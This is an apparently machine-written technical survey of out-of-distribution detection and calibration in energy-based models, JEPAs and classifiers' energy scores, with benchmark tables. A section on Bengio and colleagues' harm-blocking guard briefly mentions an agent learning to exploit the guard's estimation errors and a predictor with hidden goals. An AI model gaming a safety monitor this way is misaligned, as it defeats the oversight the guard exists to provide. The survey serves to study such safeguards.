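# Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Energy-Based and Joint-Embedding Models

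## Energies, probabilities and what safety mechanisms need

An energy-based model is a machine-learning model that assigns a single number, called an energy, to each input or to each pairing of an input with a possible answer. A lower energy means that the input more closely resembles the training data or that the answer fits the input better. For example, a model that labels photographs might give a picture of a dog an energy of 1 with the label "dog" and an energy of 4 with the label "truck". Energies need not lie between 0 and 1 or add up to any particular total.

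Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) are a newer family of models that researchers often count as energy-based. The computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed them in 2022 as models of the world that a machine can use to plan. A JEPA predicts a compressed description of what comes next, whereas a video generator would predict the pixels. The JEPA's energy is the size of its prediction error.

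Energy-based and joint-embedding models can fail on data unlike their training data. Engineers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source than the training data, and in-distribution otherwise. Alarms, backup controllers and rules for handing a case to a person all need a signal that the model is facing an input it can't handle reliably. The energy is an obvious candidate because the model already computes it. How well it works depends on whether the mechanism needs a ranking of inputs, a cut-off or a probability.

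### From energies to probabilities

The standard definitions come from LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006), in *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*. An energy function $E(x,y)$ takes an observed input $x$ and a candidate answer $y$, and inference means finding the candidate with the lowest energy:

$$y^* = \arg\min_y E(x,y)$$

With six possible labels, a program can compute all six energies and pick the smallest. In image restoration, the candidates are all possible images, so the program has to search. It often does this by following the energy downhill, and may stop at a low point that is not the lowest.

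The usual way to turn energies into probabilities is the Gibbs distribution, which comes from statistical physics:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{-\beta E(x,y)}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}e^{-\beta E(x,y')}$$

The denominator $Z$ is the partition function. It sums over every possible answer (or integrates, if the answers are continuous), and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The positive constant $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, one divided by the temperature. Take three answers with energies 1, 2 and 4:

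| Energy | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

The two columns have the same ranking but different confidence. The three energies alone don't determine whether 0.71 or 0.88 is right, because that depends on $\beta$, which someone has to choose or fit to data. Doubling every energy has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so a model whose energies happen to be twice as large will look more certain without having any more information.

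Adding a constant to all of an input's energies leaves its probabilities unchanged. Suppose a second input gives its three answers energies of 11, 12 and 14, each 10 higher than for the first input. The probabilities are the same because the extra 10 cancels in the division. A model can therefore answer well on every input while its energies are useless for comparing inputs, which OOD detection requires. The free energy, $-\log\sum_y e^{-E(x,y)}$, does reflect the added constant, since it is 0.65 for the first input and 10.65 for the second. (The "energy score", a popular detector, is this quantity computed from a classifier's raw outputs.) *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes how one energy function defines a distribution over answers given the input if $Z$ sums over answers alone, and a joint distribution over inputs and answers if $Z$ sums over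 both. Only the joint distribution determines how energies compare across inputs.

For images, that joint sum has far too many terms to compute directly. A color image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 levels in each of three channels, can take $256^{12{,}288}$ values, a number with more than 29,000 digits. For text, *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) gives the count as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the sequence length, which is about $10^{470}$ for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a sequence of 100. For video, the exponent in the image count is multiplied by the number of frames. Language models avoid the joint sum by normalizing one token at a time, over a vocabulary small enough to list, and multiplying the resulting probabilities.

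LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, still calls probabilistic modeling intractable in high-dimensional continuous domains. Computing the normalizer exactly is intractable, but his claim is too strong given what researchers can now estimate. *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (2026) compares models on 64-by-64 photographs by the bits they need per pixel channel, where fewer is better. An earlier energy-based model with an estimated normalizer scores 3.36, close to the 3.31 of flow matching, which yields normalized densities by construction. The best listed model with densities normalized by construction scores 2.99.

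Dual score matching, the technique behind that 3.36, avoids computing the sum. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026), which extends the technique, explains that it trains the energy to have the correct slope with respect to both the noisy image and the noise level. The slope with respect to the noise level ties together the energies at different noise levels. Under very heavy noise, the distribution is close to a Gaussian, whose normalizer has a known formula, and the link between noise levels lets the method use that constant to normalize the energy for clean images.

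### The case for leaving energies alone

Some decisions don't require normalization, even when it is feasible. LeCun and colleagues argued in 2006 that a robot that must steer left, steer right or go straight needs only the correct action to have the lowest energy. How much higher the other energies are doesn't matter.

Energies cause problems when a system's output goes to another program or a person, because their units are arbitrary and separately trained models may use different scales. Suppose a camera model gives "left" an energy of 1 and "right" an energy of 2, while a radar model gives them 300 and 200. With scales this different, adding the energies selects the radar model's choice whenever the two models disagree, however unreliable the radar is. According to the tutorial, engineers can calibrate energies in several ways, but the only consistent way is to turn the energies of all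 possible outputs into a normalized distribution.

The tutorial warns that the integral in $Z$ must converge, which rules out some energy functions. For example, a constant energy over an unbounded space does not correspond to any distribution. It also warns that the quality of the probabilities given by the Gibbs formula depends on how the model learned $E$ from data. The tutorial concludes that probabilistic modeling should be avoided when the application does not require it, because it is demanding.

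Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, extend the argument to JEPAs. They note that a chess program compares scores for positions and does not need probabilities. Without normalization, the designer can also choose other training objectives. Unless constrained, maximum likelihood, the usual probabilistic objective, creates an infinitely deep and narrow canyon in the energy around the training data. They acknowledge that uncertainty becomes hard to understand in terms of energies and that outputs are no longer comparable between models. As a remedy, they propose an architecture whose components do not need to pass such outputs to one another.

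That remedy doesn't suit a safety monitor well. A monitor is usually a separate component that reads another component's output and either acts on it or shows it to a person. Those are the cases in which the 2006 tutorial says calibration matters.

Units can matter even within a single planner. LeCun proposes planners that minimize a task cost together with fixed "guardrail" costs meant to ensure safety. Suppose plan A has a task cost of 1 and a guardrail cost of 3, and plan B has 2 and 0. If the planner adds them, it chooses B, whose total is 2 against A's 4. Multiplying the task costs by ten doesn't change which plan is better for the task, but the planner now chooses A, whose total is 13 against B's 20. Dai and Du likewise write that the success of adding energies depends on the accuracy and relative scale of the parts. LeCun also states in his slides that a planner can predict and quantify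 uncertainty in outcomes by varying a hidden variable that stands for whatever the model cannot foresee. Planning for the worst case then requires only a trustworthy set of possible outcomes, but planning for the average case requires a distribution over them, which raises the calibration problem again.

### How a JEPA produces an energy

A JEPA has two main parts. An encoder $f$ turns an observation into a vector, its latent. A predictor $g$ takes the latent of the present observation $x$, and often an action $a$, and guesses the latent of the next observation $x'$. Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, define the energy as the prediction error in latent space. With squared distance, and leaving out the encoding of the action, that is

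$$E(x,x',a)=\lVert g(f(x),a)-f(x')\rVert^2$$

This is the latent prediction error. The design is appealing because the encoder can drop unpredictable details, such as the flutter of leaves, and keep the position of the car.

The same freedom allows the model to collapse, with the encoder mapping every observation to the same vector. The predictor is then always right and the energy is zero for every input, so the model can't flag anything. Some remedies train the model to give high energy to mismatched pairs, and others block some of the training signal to one of the two branches. Terver and colleagues take a third approach and add a penalty on uninformative latents. Their VICReg penalty encourages a minimum spread in each coordinate of the latent and discourages coordinates from duplicating one another. Their alternative, SIGReg, pushes the distribution of latents toward a standard Gaussian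 by testing its shape along random directions.

The models depend on these penalties and on how they are weighted. In a navigation task with two rooms and a randomly placed wall, the best model of Terver and colleagues reached its goal in 97% of trials. Without a term that makes the model recover the action from two successive latents, success fell to 1%. In an image experiment with ten classes, one poor weighting of the VICReg terms gave 10% accuracy, no better than guessing.

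Preventing collapse does not by itself fix the scale of the energy. *Social-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that at zero prediction error, one can apply any invertible linear map to the latents, adjust the predictor to match, and keep the error at zero. Multiplying all latents by 10 multiplies every squared error by 100. In practice, the penalties that prevent collapse limit which maps are possible. If the latents are made to follow a standard Gaussian exactly, only rotations and reflections remain, and these do not change distances. VICReg's spread term, however, sets only a minimum spread. Zhang and colleagues also found that a linear map can translate between the latent spaces of separately trained JEPAs. But they standardized the latents before fitting that map, so the result does not show that an error of 5 means the same thing in different models.

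A JEPA's energy is easy to normalize if every point in latent space is treated as a possible outcome. For a squared distance, the Gibbs distribution is a Gaussian centered on the prediction, and $Z$ has a textbook formula. This Gaussian is of little use because its width is the same for every prediction, whether the input shows a familiar road or a blizzard. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) similarly argues that a classic JEPA models no conditional distribution and so provides no native estimate of predictive uncertainty. Several groups now add such a distribution. For instance, the predictor in *VJEPA* (2026) outputs a mean and a variance, so its uncertainty estimate can differ from case to case.

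### Ranking, threshold, probability

The 2006 tutorial lists four questions a model can be used to answer: which answer is best, which of two answers is better, whether a given answer fits, and how probable each answer is. In slides with the same title, LeCun, Chopra and colleagues state what training must achieve for each question. For the model to pick the best answer, training must give the correct answer the lowest energy, but for it to give probabilities, the "differences of energies must be just so". Safety mechanisms can be grouped in a similar way, by three requirements, each stronger than the last.

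The weakest requirement is a correct **ranking**, which is enough for triage. A hospital can sort the day's scans by energy and send the fifty highest to a radiologist. Any rescaling that preserves the order selects the same fifty. Ranking is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random OOD input is scored as less familiar than a random in-distribution one. If four familiar inputs have energies 1, 2, 3 and 4 and two unfamiliar ones have 3.5 and 5, seven of the eight pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.875, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

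An alarm or a switch to a backup controller has to respond to each input as it arrives, without a batch to rank it against, so it needs a threshold with a known error rate. A false alarm flags a familiar or safe input, while a miss lets an unfamiliar or unsafe one through. An engineer can set the false alarm rate at about 5% by scoring a held-out set of familiar inputs and placing the threshold so that 95% of them pass. Conformal calibration turns this procedure into a proven bound on the false alarm rate. The units of the energy do not matter, since the threshold moves with them. At 10,000 familiar inputs a day, though, a 5% rate means about 500 false alarms, each of which takes up someone's time.

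The share of OOD inputs that fall below this 95% threshold is called FPR95. (The name, "false positive rate at 95%", treats familiar inputs as the positive class.) Detectors with the same AUROC can have very different FPR95s. Suppose one detector separates nine-tenths of the OOD inputs perfectly but scores the remaining tenth as more familiar than anything in the training distribution. Its AUROC is 0.90 and its FPR95 is 10%. Another detector ranks every OOD input just above 90% of the familiar ones. Its AUROC is also 0.90, but all the OOD inputs fall below the threshold, so its FPR95 is 100%. The two may be equally good for triage, but an alarm set at this threshold would miss every OOD input with the second detector. FPR95 also depends on which OOD inputs the tester collected, because familiar data can fix the false alarm rate but no one has a representative sample of everything unfamiliar.

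The strongest requirement is a **probability**, which a guard needs if it blocks actions whose risk of harm is too high. The probability must be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the cases given a probability of 80% should come true. The expected calibration error measures this by grouping predictions by stated probability and averaging the gaps between each group's average stated probability and its observed frequency, weighted by group size. If a model assigns 80% to 100 cases and 60% to another 100, and 60 come true in each group, the gaps are 0.2 and 0 and the calibration error is 0.1.

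A low calibration error does not imply a good ranking. A model that predicts the overall average rate for every case is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5.

For continuous predictions, calibration error usually compares how often outcomes fall inside the predicted ranges with how often they should. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) reports an error of 0.237 for a standard image JEPA and 0.180 for a version that samples several predictions. The spread of those samples was still too narrow, and rescaling it by a single number reduced the error to 0.068. However, the rank correlation between stated uncertainty and actual error was only 0.33 across image patches and 0.16 on average within an image. Rescaling by a single number cannot improve this correlation because it does not change which predictions are ranked as more uncertain.

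A number between 0 and 1 is easily mistaken for a probability. *Look Before You Restore* (2026) studies software agents that repair damaged images, and uses a model to predict whether a repair step will do harm. Without recalibration, according to the paper, a predicted value of 0.2 does not mean a 20% harm rate. One can still use calibration data to look for a threshold on the predicted values that meets a target harm rate. With a target of 25% and five calibration sets of 215 to 229 steps each, the procedure found thresholds between 0.46 and 0.66 on four sets and no qualifying threshold on the fifth.

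### A guard that acts on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) contains the clearest proposal for a guard of this kind. It starts from a set of theories about how the world works, each with a posterior probability proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it assigned to the data so far. Each theory also assigns a probability of harm to a proposed action, and the guard rejects the action if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a limit $C$.

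Several theories may fit the evidence, and we don't know which one is right. Averaging their predictions fails if the correct theory has too little weight. Always acting on the theory that predicts the most harm is safe, but it would block almost every action. As a compromise, the paper proposes using the most cautious theory that is still plausible. It proves that when the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, after enough observations the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm never understates the true risk.

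They also prove a version without that assumption, since real data drifts. They sort the theories from most to least probable and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the highest harm estimate among the kept theories never falls below the true probability of harm. If the true theory started with a probability of 1% and one wants 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0005, so the guard has to consider some very unlikely theories.

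In a toy experiment, an agent chose repeatedly among ten options with random rewards, and a reward above a certain limit set off an explosion that ended the episode. With $\alpha$ near 0, the guard rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rarely intervened, explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the risk of options whose true risk was 50%. Even a guard that knew the true theory allowed many explosions at $C=0.1$, because 25 actions at a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Doing this calculation before choosing $C$ requires real probabilities, since an energy of 10 alone does not determine the risk over 25 steps.

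Harm here is a yes-or-no matter, so given one theory the partition function has only two terms, even when the inputs are images or video, and the probability of harm depends only on the difference between two energies. The guard is still hard to build from energies, because getting that difference right takes training on evidence about harm, which a JEPA's prediction error does not contain. The posterior over theories also involves an intractable sum, since its denominator runs over all theories. Bengio and colleagues list estimating this posterior among their open problems, along with excessive caution and the risk that an agent learns to exploit errors in the estimator.

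*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) turned the idea into a proposed guardrail for powerful AI agents, called Scientist AI. The latest version, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), compares the risk of acting with the risk of abstaining, because doing nothing can also cause harm. The system withholds its answer if the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm) exceed those of abstaining by more than a set amount, and withholding can trigger a safe fallback. If abstaining carries a 1% risk and answering a 5% risk, the excess is about 1.65. The safety proof concerns hidden goals in the predictor and measures harm by the posterior given the available data. It does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which are the mistakes one would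 expect on unfamiliar inputs.

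## The energy score of a classifier

An ordinary image classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, before it gives any probabilities. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) combined the logits into a free energy and used it to detect unfamiliar inputs. Their energy score works on an already trained classifier and needs no examples of unfamiliar data. Researchers still use it as a baseline for new detectors.

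### From logits to a free energy

Write $f_k(x)$ for the logit of class $k$ and $K$ for the number of classes. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f_j(x)}}$$

This is a Gibbs distribution at temperature 1 in which the energy of an image paired with a label is minus the logit. The denominator is the partition function over labels, so the free energy is

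$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)}$$

Before 2020, the usual baseline was the maximum softmax probability, which is the classifier's confidence in its top label. A detector would flag an image if this confidence was low. Taking the logarithm shows how confidence relates to the energy:

$$\log\max_k p(k\mid x)=E(x)+f_{\max}(x)$$

Here $f_{\max}$ is the largest logit. Familiar images tend to have low energy and a high $f_{\max}$, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images.

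Liu and colleagues compare two images using a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The classifier's confidence was 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 on a house number from another collection, SVHN. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, respectively. A detector that flags energies above −9 would catch the house number and pass the CIFAR-10 image, whereas a confidence threshold would have to fall between 0.99 and 1.0.

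For a given top logit $f_{\max}$, the energy lies between $-f_{\max}-\log K$ and $-f_{\max}$, a range of 2.3 for ten classes. It is lower when more of the other logits are close to $f_{\max}$. If all ten logits equal 8, the energy is −10.3. If one logit is 10 and the other nine are 0, the energy is −10.0. A low energy therefore does not mean that the label is reliable, since the first input counts as slightly more familiar even though the classifier gives all ten labels the same probability.

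The sign of the score causes confusion. Liu and colleagues plot the negative energy so that familiar inputs score higher. The university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) give the formula above but state that OOD inputs usually get the lower value, when they usually get the higher one. Anyone setting a detection threshold should check on real data which inputs score higher.

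### Results on CIFAR-10

Liu and colleagues tested the score on six sets of unfamiliar images, using a WideResNet, a type of convolutional network. Four of the six sets show scenes such as rooms and streets.

| Unfamiliar images | FPR95, confidence | FPR95, energy | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.28% | 52.79% | 0.885 | 0.852 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 48.49% | 35.59% | 0.919 | 0.910 |
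| Places365 | 59.48% | 40.14% | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.80% | 8.26% | 0.957 | 0.984 |
| LSUN, resized | 52.15% | 27.58% | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| iSUN | 56.03% | 33.68% | 0.898 | 0.926 |
| Average | 51.04% | 33.01% | 0.909 | 0.919 |

The average share of missed images fell by 18 percentage points, but the AUROC rose by only one point. On textures and house numbers, the AUROC fell even though fewer of these images got past the 95% threshold. This can happen only if the energy score does worse than confidence at some other thresholds. Some texture images must have energies so low that they rank ahead of many CIFAR-10 images. The energy score therefore clearly improved detection at the 95% threshold, but it improved ranking only slightly, if at all.

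With CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the energy score reduced the average FPR95 from 80.41% to 73.60%, so the detector still missed almost three-quarters of the unfamiliar images. An older method reached 54.04%. It measures the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each feature normally varies, from an image's features to the nearest class. Unlike the energy score, this method has settings to tune, sometimes with extra data.

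The energy score has only one possible setting, the temperature $T$. Liu and colleagues varied $T$ from 1 to 1,000 in the general formula $-T\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T}$ and found that higher temperatures made detection worse. At a very high temperature, the formula reduces to a constant minus the average logit. The average logit is the part of the energy that a classifier's training loss does not determine.

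### What the training loss leaves open

Liu and colleagues argue that the energy score works because it follows the probability density of the inputs, meaning how common images like this one are in the training distribution. Later work has repeated the argument. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022), for instance, calls the score "provably aligned" with the density. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, spell out the reasoning. The energy defines a density $p(x)=e^{-E(x)}/Z$, and so

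$$-\log p(x)=E(x)+\log Z$$

Since $Z$ is the same for every input, ranking inputs by energy is the same as ranking them by this density.

The algebra is correct, but $p$ is the density that the energy function defines, which need not resemble the density of the training data. The two densities match only if training makes them match, which ordinary classifier training isn't designed to do.

A classifier usually learns by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(y\mid x)$, where $y$ is the correct label. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to all of an input's logits leaves the probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged, but it changes the energy from $E(x)$ to $E(x)-g(x)$. If we choose $g(x)=2E(x)$, the new energy is $-E(x)$, which reverses the ranking of inputs. An energy-based detector with an AUROC of 0.92 would then have an AUROC of 0.08. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't guarantee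 that the energy follows the density, or even that familiar inputs get lower energy than unfamiliar ones.

Defenders of the score have a reply. Liu and colleagues point out that training pushes down the energy of familiar data. One can check this by treating the logits as free to move. A small training step of size $\eta$ raises the correct logit in proportion to $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label, and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own probability. The energy changes by

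$$\Delta E=-\eta\Big[p_y(1-p_y)-\sum_{j\neq y}p_j^2\Big]$$

If three classes have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the energy falls by $0.14\eta$ when the first class is correct and rises by $0.36\eta$ when the third is. The energy cannot rise when the correct label already has the highest probability, as it does for most training images late in training.

The reply explains why familiar images tend to have low energies, but not why unfamiliar images should have higher ones. The same weights produce the logits for all images, so an update that lowers the energy of a dog photograph may also lower the energy of a photograph of a wolf or a house number.

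A NeurIPS (2020) reviewer of the paper raised a related problem, asking why an ordinary classifier's energy should detect OOD inputs so much better than the energy of JEM, a classifier that also learns a density over images. JEM's log-density equals its negative energy minus a constant. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, JEM's density separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.67, against 0.91 for the energy score. The networks also differ in other ways, so the gap may have other causes. Still, if the energy score worked because it follows the density, JEM should have done better. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier findings that densities from deep generative models are unreliable for OOD detection, so density is an odd basis for defending the score.

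### What fixes the score in practice

A standard network has less freedom than the argument about $g(x)$ suggests, because its last layer is usually linear. An encoder turns the image into a feature vector $h(x)$. Each class has a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$, which give the logit $f_k(x)=w_k\cdot h(x)+b_k$. The last layer can shift all logits by the same amount only if the weight vectors share a common component.

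The cross-entropy loss has no effect on that common part. For each training image, its gradients with respect to the $K$ weight vectors add up to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves their average where the random starting values put it. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, then pulls the average toward zero. (Adaptive optimizers such as Adam rescale each weight's update separately, so with them the average can drift.)

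The effect on the energy follows from averaging $\log p(k\mid x)=f_k(x)+E(x)$ over all classes:

$$E(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(k\mid x)-\bar f(x)$$

Here $\bar f(x)$ is the average logit. Once weight decay has removed the common part of the weights, $\bar f$ is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The energy then depends only on the softmax probabilities, but on all of them, including the tiny ones. Suppose two images both have a top probability of 0.99 among ten classes. If the other nine classes share the remaining 0.01 evenly, the average log-probability is −6.1. If one of the nine has almost all of it and the other eight have $10^{-8}$ each, the average is −15.2. Both images have the same confidence, but the energy ranks the second as far more familiar.

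Weight decay determines the shift but not the size of the logits, which depends heavily on the length, or norm, of the feature vector. Ignoring the constants $b_k$, doubling the length of $h(x)$ doubles every logit. Longer features usually reduce the loss on a correctly classified training image, so training tends to lengthen the features of such images. Unfamiliar images are not used in training, and the energy score works to the extent that they happen to produce shorter features, or features that match no class well.

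The architecture affects whether this happens. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that such networks can have arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. They present this as a weakness of softmax confidence, but it also affects the energy. As an input to a ReLU network is scaled up, the logits eventually change linearly with the scale. If the average logit stays near zero, confidence can approach 1 in this way only if the top logit grows without limit, which makes the energy fall without limit.

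Some training methods control these lengths directly. *RankOOD* (2025) describes LogitNorm, which keeps the norm of the logit vector fixed during training and substantially improves the separation detectors can achieve. With a fixed norm, a network can't reduce its loss by making all its logits larger. The fixed norm also discourages a common shift, which would use up part of the norm that could have separated the classes. *T2FNorm* (Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, 2024) normalizes the features instead.

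### Fine-tuning with two margins

One can also train the energy itself. Liu and colleagues continue training a finished classifier on its original data together with a large collection of other images, which serve as examples of the unfamiliar. To the cross-entropy loss they add a penalty with two margins:

$$L_{\text{energy}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x))^2\big]$$

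The first term is an average over familiar images and penalizes energies above $m_{\text{in}}$. The second is an average over the auxiliary outliers and penalizes energies below $m_{\text{out}}$. The best margins for CIFAR-10, according to the paper's appendix, were −23 for familiar images and −5 for outliers. An image with an energy of −14 is 9 units on the wrong side of its margin whichever group it belongs to, so it adds 81 to its term. (The paper's main text lists the candidate values the other way round. With the margins reversed, the penalty would be zero for every image with an energy between −23 and −5, and no gap would form.)

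Unlike cross-entropy, this penalty depends on the energies themselves, so a network can no longer shift its logits freely. Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin on the difference between familiar and outlier energies. The difference could become stable while the energies did not, which would be a problem for a detector with a fixed energy threshold.

The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, with its CIFAR images removed. Fine-tuning took about six minutes on one graphics processor. An earlier method, Outlier Exposure, trains the softmax probabilities to be equal across classes on outliers. It lowered the average FPR95 of softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 from 51.04% to 8.53%, and energy fine-tuning with the same data reached 3.32%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the outlier images. Classification error stayed close to 5%.

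On CIFAR-100, energy fine-tuning missed 47.55% of outlier images, against 58.10% for Outlier Exposure, but the benefit was uneven. Fine-tuning cut the share of missed images from 85.82% to 28.97% for house numbers, and only from 79.47% to 64.83% for resized LSUN scenes. The Mahalanobis method, without fine-tuning on outliers, missed only 21.23% of the LSUN scenes. The benefit of fine-tuning depends on how well the chosen outliers represent the inputs the system later receives.

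Wu and colleagues note that good outlier collections are also scarce in fields such as medical and industrial imaging. They create substitutes by transforming the training images, for example by rotating them or filtering them to show only edges, and train the classifier to give the altered images higher energies than the originals.

### When features change but logits don't

The last layer of a classifier often has more inputs than outputs, so it has to discard information. *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how this affects the energy score. If the columns of a matrix $W$ are the weight vectors, the logits are $W^\top h(x)$. A change $\delta$ in the features that satisfies $W^\top\delta=0$ leaves every logit, and therefore the energy, unchanged. These changes form the null space of the layer.

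If a classifier has three features and two classes, and its logits are the first two features, then the feature vectors (5, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 100) both have an energy of −5.02. They have the same energy even though they are far apart and perhaps no training image has a third feature near 100. With $d$ features and $K$ classes, the null space of the final linear layer has at least $d-K$ dimensions. The network that Isaac-Medina and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 has 128 features and ten classes, so features can move in at least 118 directions without changing the energy. These movements also don't change softmax confidence or any other score computed from the logits alone.

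Some directions outside the null space affect the logits only slightly. The smallest nonzero singular value of $W$ is the least factor by which the layer scales a feature change orthogonal to the null space. If this value is 0.01, a feature change of length 10 in the weakest such direction changes the logits by a vector of length 0.1, and the energy by at most 0.1.

Isaac-Medina and colleagues propose two remedies: an extra linear layer that reduces the number of features before the logits, and a penalty that grows as the smallest singular value shrinks. They add these to detectors that already train the energy on artificial outliers. VOS and FFS create the outliers in feature space, while Dream-OOD makes them with an image generator.

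With 96 features and the penalty, the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 fell from 33.30% to 25.48% for VOS and from 33.96% to 24.93% for FFS. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in a hundred classes, 100 features and the penalty lowered Dream-OOD's FPR95 from 39.98% to 35.93% and raised its AUROC from 0.916 to 0.931. These results come from the best of several settings, and each model was trained with one fixed random seed.

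It is less clear that the null space explains the gains. Two consecutive linear layers amount to one, so the original 128 features can still move in at least 118 directions without changing any of the ten logits. Any benefit must come from how the narrower layer changes training. Reducing the features to ten, which leaves the last layer with no null space if its weights are independent, made VOS worse than the original, with an FPR95 of 37.18%. For FFS, the penalty alone reached 25.24%, nearly the full improvement. On ImageNet-100, by contrast, reducing the features to 100 gave 35.60% on its own, while the penalty alone raised the FPR95 to 65.90%.

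A better last layer could not remove every blind spot, because the energy reduces all the logits to one number. For example, logits of 5 and 0 give the same energy as logits of 0 and 5. The blind spot in the last layer's null space is still a good reason to pair the energy with a score that uses the features directly, such as the distance to the nearest training images.

### Benchmarks and field tests since 2025

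The energy score is still a standard detector. *TriScore* (October 2026) includes it among the 15 existing detectors it compares on OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, and uses an energy as one of the three components of its own method. Several other popular detectors compute an energy after altering a network's internal activations. ReAct, for example, clips unusually large ones.

How well such detectors work depends on how the classifier was trained. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors, including the energy score, on 56 classifiers. The classifiers were all ResNet-50s trained on the same ImageNet photographs, but with different training methods. No detector was best for every classifier. The AUROC averaged over all detectors rose with classification accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, and declined slightly above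 that.

Aggressive regularization, such as training on blends of two images, is a plausible cause of the decline. According to Krumpl and colleagues, it squeezes the top logits into a narrower range, so those of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. The energy stays close to minus the top logit, so the energies of the two groups should overlap more too. Label smoothing, another common technique, can limit how far the correct logit rises above the others. It replaces a target probability of 1 with, say, 0.9 and spreads the rest over all classes. With a thousand classes, the loss is then lowest when the correct logit is about 9.1 above the others. A larger gap increases the loss, whereas with ordinary labels it would always reduce it.

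Krumpl and colleagues found that the performance of ReAct and SCALE, another detector that alters activations, dropped markedly when the classifier was highly accurate. Methods based on the geometry or statistics of the features declined less. An engineer who replaces a classifier with a more accurate version of the same network may therefore get worse out-of-distribution detection, and should test the detector again.

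The energy score also leaves information in the network unused. In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2025) applied the energy formula to every layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The logits gave an AUROC of 0.876 on images similar to the training data and 0.912 on very different ones, while the best hidden layer gave 0.903 and 0.960. However, they needed to know which images were unfamiliar to pick that layer. They also needed this knowledge to decide whether high or low energy indicated an unfamiliar image, because some well-performing layers gave unfamiliar images lower energies. When they combined all layers without this knowledge, the best of three methods reached only 0.851 and 0.890, worse than the logits alone.

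The energy score performed much worse in a test outside the usual benchmarks. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained a ResNet-18 to sort photographs of apple leaves into healthy leaves and four diseases. The unfamiliar images showed cars, textures and flowers. Some methods were also trained on 1,600 outlier images from a collection chosen because ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel its images. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

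| Method | Outlier images in training | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | No | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Energy score | No | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | No | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Outlier Exposure | Yes | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy fine-tuning | Yes | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Extra class for unfamiliar images | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

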